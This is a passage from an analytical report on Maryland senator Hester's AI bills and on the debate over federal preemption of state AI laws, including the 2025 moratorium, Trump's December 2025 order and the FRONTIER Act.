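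In 2025 the legislature did pass HB 956, which created the Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence Implementation. TechNet had supported a workgroup bill in the House that February. The workgroup covers much the same subjects as SB 936, including the duties of developers and deployers, consumer rights, disclosure and enforcement by the Attorney General. It can only recommend rules.

The workgroup started slowly. Its first annual report to the legislature, the University of Maryland Center for Cyber, Health, and Hazard Strategies' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Implementation Workgroup Annual Report* (2026), is dated July 1, 2026, three weeks before the workgroup first met. According to the minutes of that meeting (Maryland AI Workgroup, 2026), the report covered the basics of setting up the group. The members, who did not yet have a chair, adopted bylaws and suggested topics ranging from hiring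 bias to a state-owned large language model.

Hester has no seat on the workgroup. Maryland State Archives' *Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence Implementation* shows that all six of the Senate president's seats were vacant in November 2026, though the group had a chair by then, the lawyer Garylene Javier. Hester is indirectly connected to the group through its staff lead, Ben Yelin, who worked with her on the 2023 research, and through a member, Matthew Kilbane of the Maryland Veterans Chamber of Commerce, who testified for amending SB 936.

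The next report is due on July 1, 2027, after that year's legislative session. Unless the workgroup publishes something sooner, lawmakers will not be able to act on its findings until January 2028, almost three years after Hester introduced SB 936.

### Narrower bills in 2026

Hester's 2026 bills each dealt with a particular use of AI. Two became law.

The first, SB 141, addresses election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. After a credible report of election misinformation, the law requires the State Administrator of Elections to take certain actions and allows the administrator to take others. It also makes it a crime to spread election misinformation with AI deepfakes, according to *Slate of Maryland election reform bills set to go into law*, a news story that Senator Cheryl Kagan reposted. The Senate passed the bill 44–0, and the Maryland General Assembly's *Election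 Law* lists it as Chapter 444. It took effect on June 1, in time for the midterms. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* counted Maryland as the 30th state with such a law.

The second was SB 720, the AI Ready Schools Act, which passed the House 129–8 on the last day of the session (LegiScan's *MD SB720* (2026)). Governor Moore signed it on May 26. The State Department of Education must publish guidance on AI, and local school systems then have 120 days to adopt a policy. The department had been working on guidance since the previous fall (Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*), so the law made that work a legal requirement and added a deadline. Hester also sponsored a bill on AI in higher education, which the legislature passed (The Diamondback's *Maryland General Assembly passes bills to boost AI literacy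 in K-12 schools*).

Her chatbot bill, SB 827, was the closest successor to SB 936. It would have regulated how companies design chatbots and offer them to the public, with safety and privacy protections, mandatory warnings and extra safeguards for children under 13 (Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability*). The Finance Committee heard the bill on March 12. TechNet and the Association of National Advertisers opposed it, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026).

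A rival bill on companion chatbots, HB 952, got further, passing the House and receiving a Senate hearing on March 26. But EPIC (2026) told senators that the draft would not prevent the harms it targeted and could expose Maryland to lawsuits. Neither chatbot bill was among the four AI bills that AI Law Wiki (2026) listed as awaiting the governor's signature in April, so both apparently died in the Senate.

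The outcome of SB 8, on AI and deepfakes in identity fraud, is less certain. It had a Senate hearing on January 22. The wiki's list includes a deepfake bill besides SB 141, probably SB 8 or its House companion, but that would show only that the bill passed, not that Moore signed it.

The timing only partly supports the idea that Hester turned to easier subjects after losing on SB 936. She had already introduced SB 361, an earlier version of the election bill, in the same 2025 session as SB 936. She also had not given up on regulating technology companies, since SB 827 would have placed new duties on them.

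The chatbot bill was also narrow, but it failed in the same committee as SB 936, and TechNet opposed both. Narrowness alone therefore does not explain why some of her bills passed. The schools act mostly gives instructions to public bodies, and the election law targets people who spread deepfakes and assigns work to a state official. SB 936 and SB 827 would both have required companies to change their products or how they used them, though two bills are not many to generalize from.

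### Governor Moore's framework

Moore entered the debate over private companies' AI late. When a reporter asked him on September 4, 2026, about his plan for workers who lose their jobs to AI, he talked about guardrails and community involvement but did not describe a specific program, according to WBFF's *Wes Moore says Marylanders have reason 'to be concerned' about AI* (2026). A state research project had preliminarily estimated that 39.6% of Maryland's workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, but this was not a forecast of job losses.

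On September 22, Governor Wes Moore announced a framework of principles for developing, deploying and regulating AI, centered on communities, workers and children. His office's *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders* (2026) presents it as a response to the lack of federal guardrails, the same reason Hester and the other lawmakers gave for state action in their 2024 letter. *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate* (Wood, 2026) describes it as a series of proposals to regulate AI.

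A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but broad new duties for private companies, like those in SB 936, would need legislation. Moore's support could make such a bill easier to pass when the legislature returns in January 2027. It would still have to get through the Senate, where both SB 936 and SB 827 stalled.

Moore, who chairs the National Governors Association, has also looked for allies outside Maryland. Around October 1, he said he was forming a bipartisan group of governors with Mike Braun, Indiana's Republican governor, to develop an AI framework. *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026) quoted him as saying that without federal leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands."

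## Hester's case against federal preemption of state AI laws

Less than three months after the hearing on SB 936, House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing laws like it for ten years. Hester argued against the plan in interviews and an article. The Senate dropped the plan, but she has kept criticizing federal preemption since then.

### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium first appeared in May 2025 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's part of a large budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, though they could still have passed such laws.

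Republicans could pass a budget bill without Democratic votes because it avoided a filibuster in the Senate. However, the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions only incidentally connected to the budget. In *Policy analysis*, Zweifel-Keegan suggests that this is why the committee put the moratorium next to $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems with commercial AI. Republicans could then argue that a patchwork of state laws would make those systems harder to buy.

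The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). The Senate's June 5 text kept the ten-year ban but made it a condition of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a leading opponent of the moratorium. Built In's *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation* describes a version with a five-year "temporary pause," which the Senate parliamentarian allowed under the Byrd rule.

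Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, then negotiated exceptions with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and creative artists. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* reported.

The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was, because at least some of the 99 senators could accept preemption on other terms. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who favored a moratorium, called the final text "simply not workable" and wanted a long-term solution. Blackburn had objected in May to a moratorium before a preemptive federal law, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

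### Hester's article with Gary Marcus

On May 19, while the bill was still in the House, the legal and policy site Lawfare published Hester and Marcus (2025), *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*. Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He and Hester adapted the article from an open letter that seven other state legislators co-signed.

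Their best argument was that Congress would block state laws without setting a federal standard to replace them. LawAI, a legal think tank that supports some preemption, agrees that the moratorium would have replaced AI-specific state laws with "essentially nothing."

But Hester and Marcus exaggerated how much state law would disappear. They wrote that the measure would stop states from regulating AI "in any way" and undo "literally every bit" of state privacy legislation. Both claims are wrong, because the committee's text spared laws that treated AI the same as other technology with comparable functions, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. Hester and Marcus also listed discriminatory lending among the harms states would be unable to address, but Maryland could still have enforced its ordinary discrimination laws against a lender, whether a loan officer or an algorithm had rejected the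 applicant.

Zweifel-Keegan concluded that states would lose their rules on automated decisions but could probably enforce the rest of their privacy laws. Cantwell's summary supports this, and it is good evidence because she had reason to make the moratorium sound broad. Under the moratorium, Maryland could not have enforced residents' right to opt out of AI profiling or required companies to assess its risks. Those losses matter, but they are much smaller than the ones the article described.

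Hester and Marcus also argued that states were already governing AI. In 2024, 31 states, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands had enacted AI legislation or resolutions, and at least 27 states had passed laws on deepfakes. The first figure reflects legislative activity more than regulation, since it includes advisory councils and grant programs. Their main example of a comprehensive law was Colorado's, which had not yet taken effect. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before its postponed start date.

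Their evidence about public opinion is weaker still. They cited polls in which 82% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 67% doubted that government oversight would be sufficient or timely. These figures show demand for oversight, but none measures support for state regulation, and the 82% figure could just as easily support a national standard.

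In the article, Hester and Marcus blamed the moratorium on technology companies that wanted to escape state rules. They quoted a Politico report that OpenAI, Meta, Google, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were lobbying against state laws they disliked. According to the same report, the companies were asking for national rules rather than none. Hester and Marcus claimed that the industry had worked on the provision "behind closed doors" but did not show who had written it. Some support was public and came from smaller firms. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* lists the National Small Business Association among the moratorium's supporters.

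After the Senate vote, Hester told Privacy Daily that the moratorium would have affected state laws on privacy, cybersecurity, energy and health care. It probably would not have affected her own 2022 cybersecurity laws, which cover government computer systems whether or not they use AI. She added that states are closest to their citizens and respond faster than the federal government. Maryland's record supports this only in part, since the state has early rules for its own agencies but no general law on private companies' AI.

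### The Tenth Amendment

Hester and Marcus wrote that the moratorium was "likely at odds" with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people any powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government or deny the states. In Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025), Hester went further and called the proposal overreach outside Congress's authority.

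But the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and companies sell AI across state lines. Hester and Marcus expected the moratorium's defenders to point this out. They predicted years of lawsuits but did not explain why the states should win them. *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces a later version of the text that covered only AI that had entered interstate commerce, presumably to strengthen the moratorium's legal basis.

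Congress had also placed a similar limit on states in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred them from imposing new taxes on internet access, at first for three years. Zweifel-Keegan thought AI development was less closely tied to interstate commerce than taxes on online sales were, and he expected legal challenges. Even so, courts have read the commerce power broadly, so a general claim that Congress cannot limit state AI laws would probably fail.

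The states have a better argument in the rule against commandeering. Under this rule, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state governments to make or administer policy for it. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that a valid preemption law must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must regulate private actors rather than states.

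The moratorium barred states from enforcing certain laws, which sounds like a command to states. But the 1978 law that deregulated airlines used similar wording, and in *Murphy* the Court treated it as valid because it in effect gave airlines a right to operate without certain state rules. The moratorium's supporters could argue that it gave AI companies the same kind of right. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classifies the moratorium as express preemption, which would make it constitutional under *Murphy*.

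This defense is much weaker for Hester's 2024 Act. No company has a general right to sell software to Maryland, so a ban on enforcing the state's purchasing rules would mostly control how the state runs its own offices. This may have been her best constitutional argument, but the article does not make it.

The Senate's version, which attached the condition to broadband money, would have been harder to challenge because a state could have kept its AI laws by refusing the money. Congress may attach conditions to grants as long as states have a real choice.

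### The patchwork argument

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for preemption in Lawfare ten days before Hester's article appeared there. They warned that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American innovation as competition with China intensified. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related measures pending across the country and said they would damage competition, investment and the formation of new businesses.

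The argument is strongest for small companies. A developer usually wants to offer the same product nationwide, so it has to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, build different versions or leave some states. A large company can pay lawyers to handle this, but a startup may not be able to afford them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, accepts that preemption could in principle spare startups high compliance costs. Frazier argues more optimistically, in an article that Libertarian Guide reposted as *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move*, that a predictable national approach would help AI reach the people who need it most.

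On December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, cited some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States could also define the same AI product differently. Schruers said some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

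Hester and her co-signers answered Frazier and Thierer in the open letter, but the Lawfare article does not include their reply. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues argued that the two men had presented a false choice between state laws and a coherent federal law, because Congress had not passed such a law and probably would not. This argument is convincing against the moratorium, but it does not answer the case for a federal law that sets real standards. The signatories did not claim that it did, and wrote "more power to them" if Washington wanted to pass a comprehensive law "with teeth."

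Their reply on China is weaker. They argued that American and Chinese companies were building the same kinds of models, so neither country would keep its lead for long, and that trillion-dollar companies could easily afford the "relatively modest" costs of regulation. They criticized Frazier and Thierer for not estimating those costs but did not estimate them either, and they ignored startups. They also noted that China regulates AI more than the United States does and has still caught up. But China's rules are national, so they show little about the cost of following 50 sets of state rules.

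The figure of 1,000 measures overstates the size of the patchwork, since most bills fail. ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* reports that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025.

States could also reduce the problem by passing matching laws. Hester told Maryland Reporter in March 2026 that legislators in both parties were "all trying to pass the same type of bills." This approach has not yet worked for the kind of law she proposed in SB 936. The Virginia and Maryland bills failed, and Colorado replaced its law with one based mainly on notice.

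### How bipartisan was the opposition?

All eight state legislators behind the open letter, including Hester, were Democrats. On May 13, Hester told Privacy Daily that members of the multistate group were preparing a letter and that she was contacting Republicans who had signed the group's December 2024 letter. If this was the letter she published with Marcus, none of those Republicans joined.

Republicans opposed the moratorium separately from Hester's letter. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas state representative who wrote his state's AI law, complained directly to Senator John Cornyn and to Cruz's staff. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, as did Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. Hester's claim that resistance crossed party lines is therefore fair, although her letter is not evidence of that.

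In March 2026, Hester said she served on a large task force of state legislators on AI and cybersecurity that was "half Republican and half Democrat." She said all its members agreed that states should have rights and that AI needed regulation. She did not name the group, but it could be the National Conference of State Legislatures' task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy. The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group fits less well, since Democrats held most of the seats on its steering committee.

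She added that the members "would all just love to have the federal government do something." This remark, like the open letter, suggests she objects mainly to preemption without federal rules. She has not made clear whether she would accept a strong federal law that stopped Maryland from going further.

### Preemption after the moratorium

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, and President Trump promoted the idea on social media the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described this as a renewed attempt to block enforcement. The attempt did not produce a statute.

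On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. The text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and uses four main tools against state laws:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some broadband money.
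- Federal agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must consider whether federal rules override state ones.

Hester seems to have made no widely reported comment on the defense bill or the order at the time. It is unclear whether she signed any letters from state lawmakers opposing them. By March 2026 she was criticizing the administration's efforts to preempt state laws.

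An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and agencies were slow to act on this one. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor the broadband policy, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). On July 1, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's reply that the FTC has no authority to do this.

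Federal pressure may still have influenced states. Colorado rewrote its law while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled. But the state had postponed the law before Trump's order, so the lawsuits were not the only reason. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's bill on advanced AI died after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back.

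The leading proposal in Congress is now much narrower than the moratorium. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits. States could not impose new duties on developers in those areas to address catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons.

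None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

### Which Maryland measures would preemption reach?

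The moratorium, the executive order and the FRONTIER Act would affect Hester's work very differently. Parts of the comparison are hypothetical because SB 936 never became law and SB 141, the election deepfake law, passed after the moratorium had failed.

| Measure | Moratorium (House text) | December 2025 order | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 818, state agencies' AI | Probably stops enforcement for commercial AI | Allows lawsuits, but one is unlikely | Leaves it alone |
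| SB 936, private companies' AI | Stops enforcement of nearly all of it | Would make it a likely target | Probably leaves it alone |
| SB 141, election deepfakes | Allows criminal penalties but probably not civil ones | Allows lawsuits | Leaves it alone |

Zweifel-Keegan found the moratorium's effect on states' own use of AI "less clear." Cantwell's summary names Maryland's 2024 Act (SB 818) and concludes that the state could not enforce the Act's rules for commercial AI, though it could still govern AI it developed itself. For example, DoIT could not use the Act to block the purchase of the benefits-screening tool described earlier if it came from a vendor, but the Act would still apply if state employees built it.

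The executive order directs officials to recommend a federal law that does not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on how state governments buy and use AI. This exemption covers only the recommendation, not the order's sections on lawsuits and funding. SB 818 would still be an odd target, because it mainly regulates Maryland's own agencies.

**SB 936** would have been much more exposed to preemption. Colorado's original law, which imposed the same duty of reasonable care, was a standard example of what the moratorium would block, and the order criticizes it by name. Under the moratorium, the rejected job applicant in the earlier example would have lost her rights to notice, correction and a human appeal, though she could still have filed an ordinary sex discrimination complaint.

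SB 141 relies partly on criminal penalties, which Cantwell's summary says the moratorium would not have affected. Zweifel-Keegan's account of the earlier committee draft does not mention this exception, so the House may have added it later. The moratorium would probably have made any civil penalties unenforceable. The executive order has no exemption for election laws.

The FRONTIER Act would probably affect none of the three. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Act's targets as laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois. The Act expressly preserves state purchasing rules, general laws, and rules for companies and people who use AI. SB 936's duties for developers are the least certain case, but they concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.
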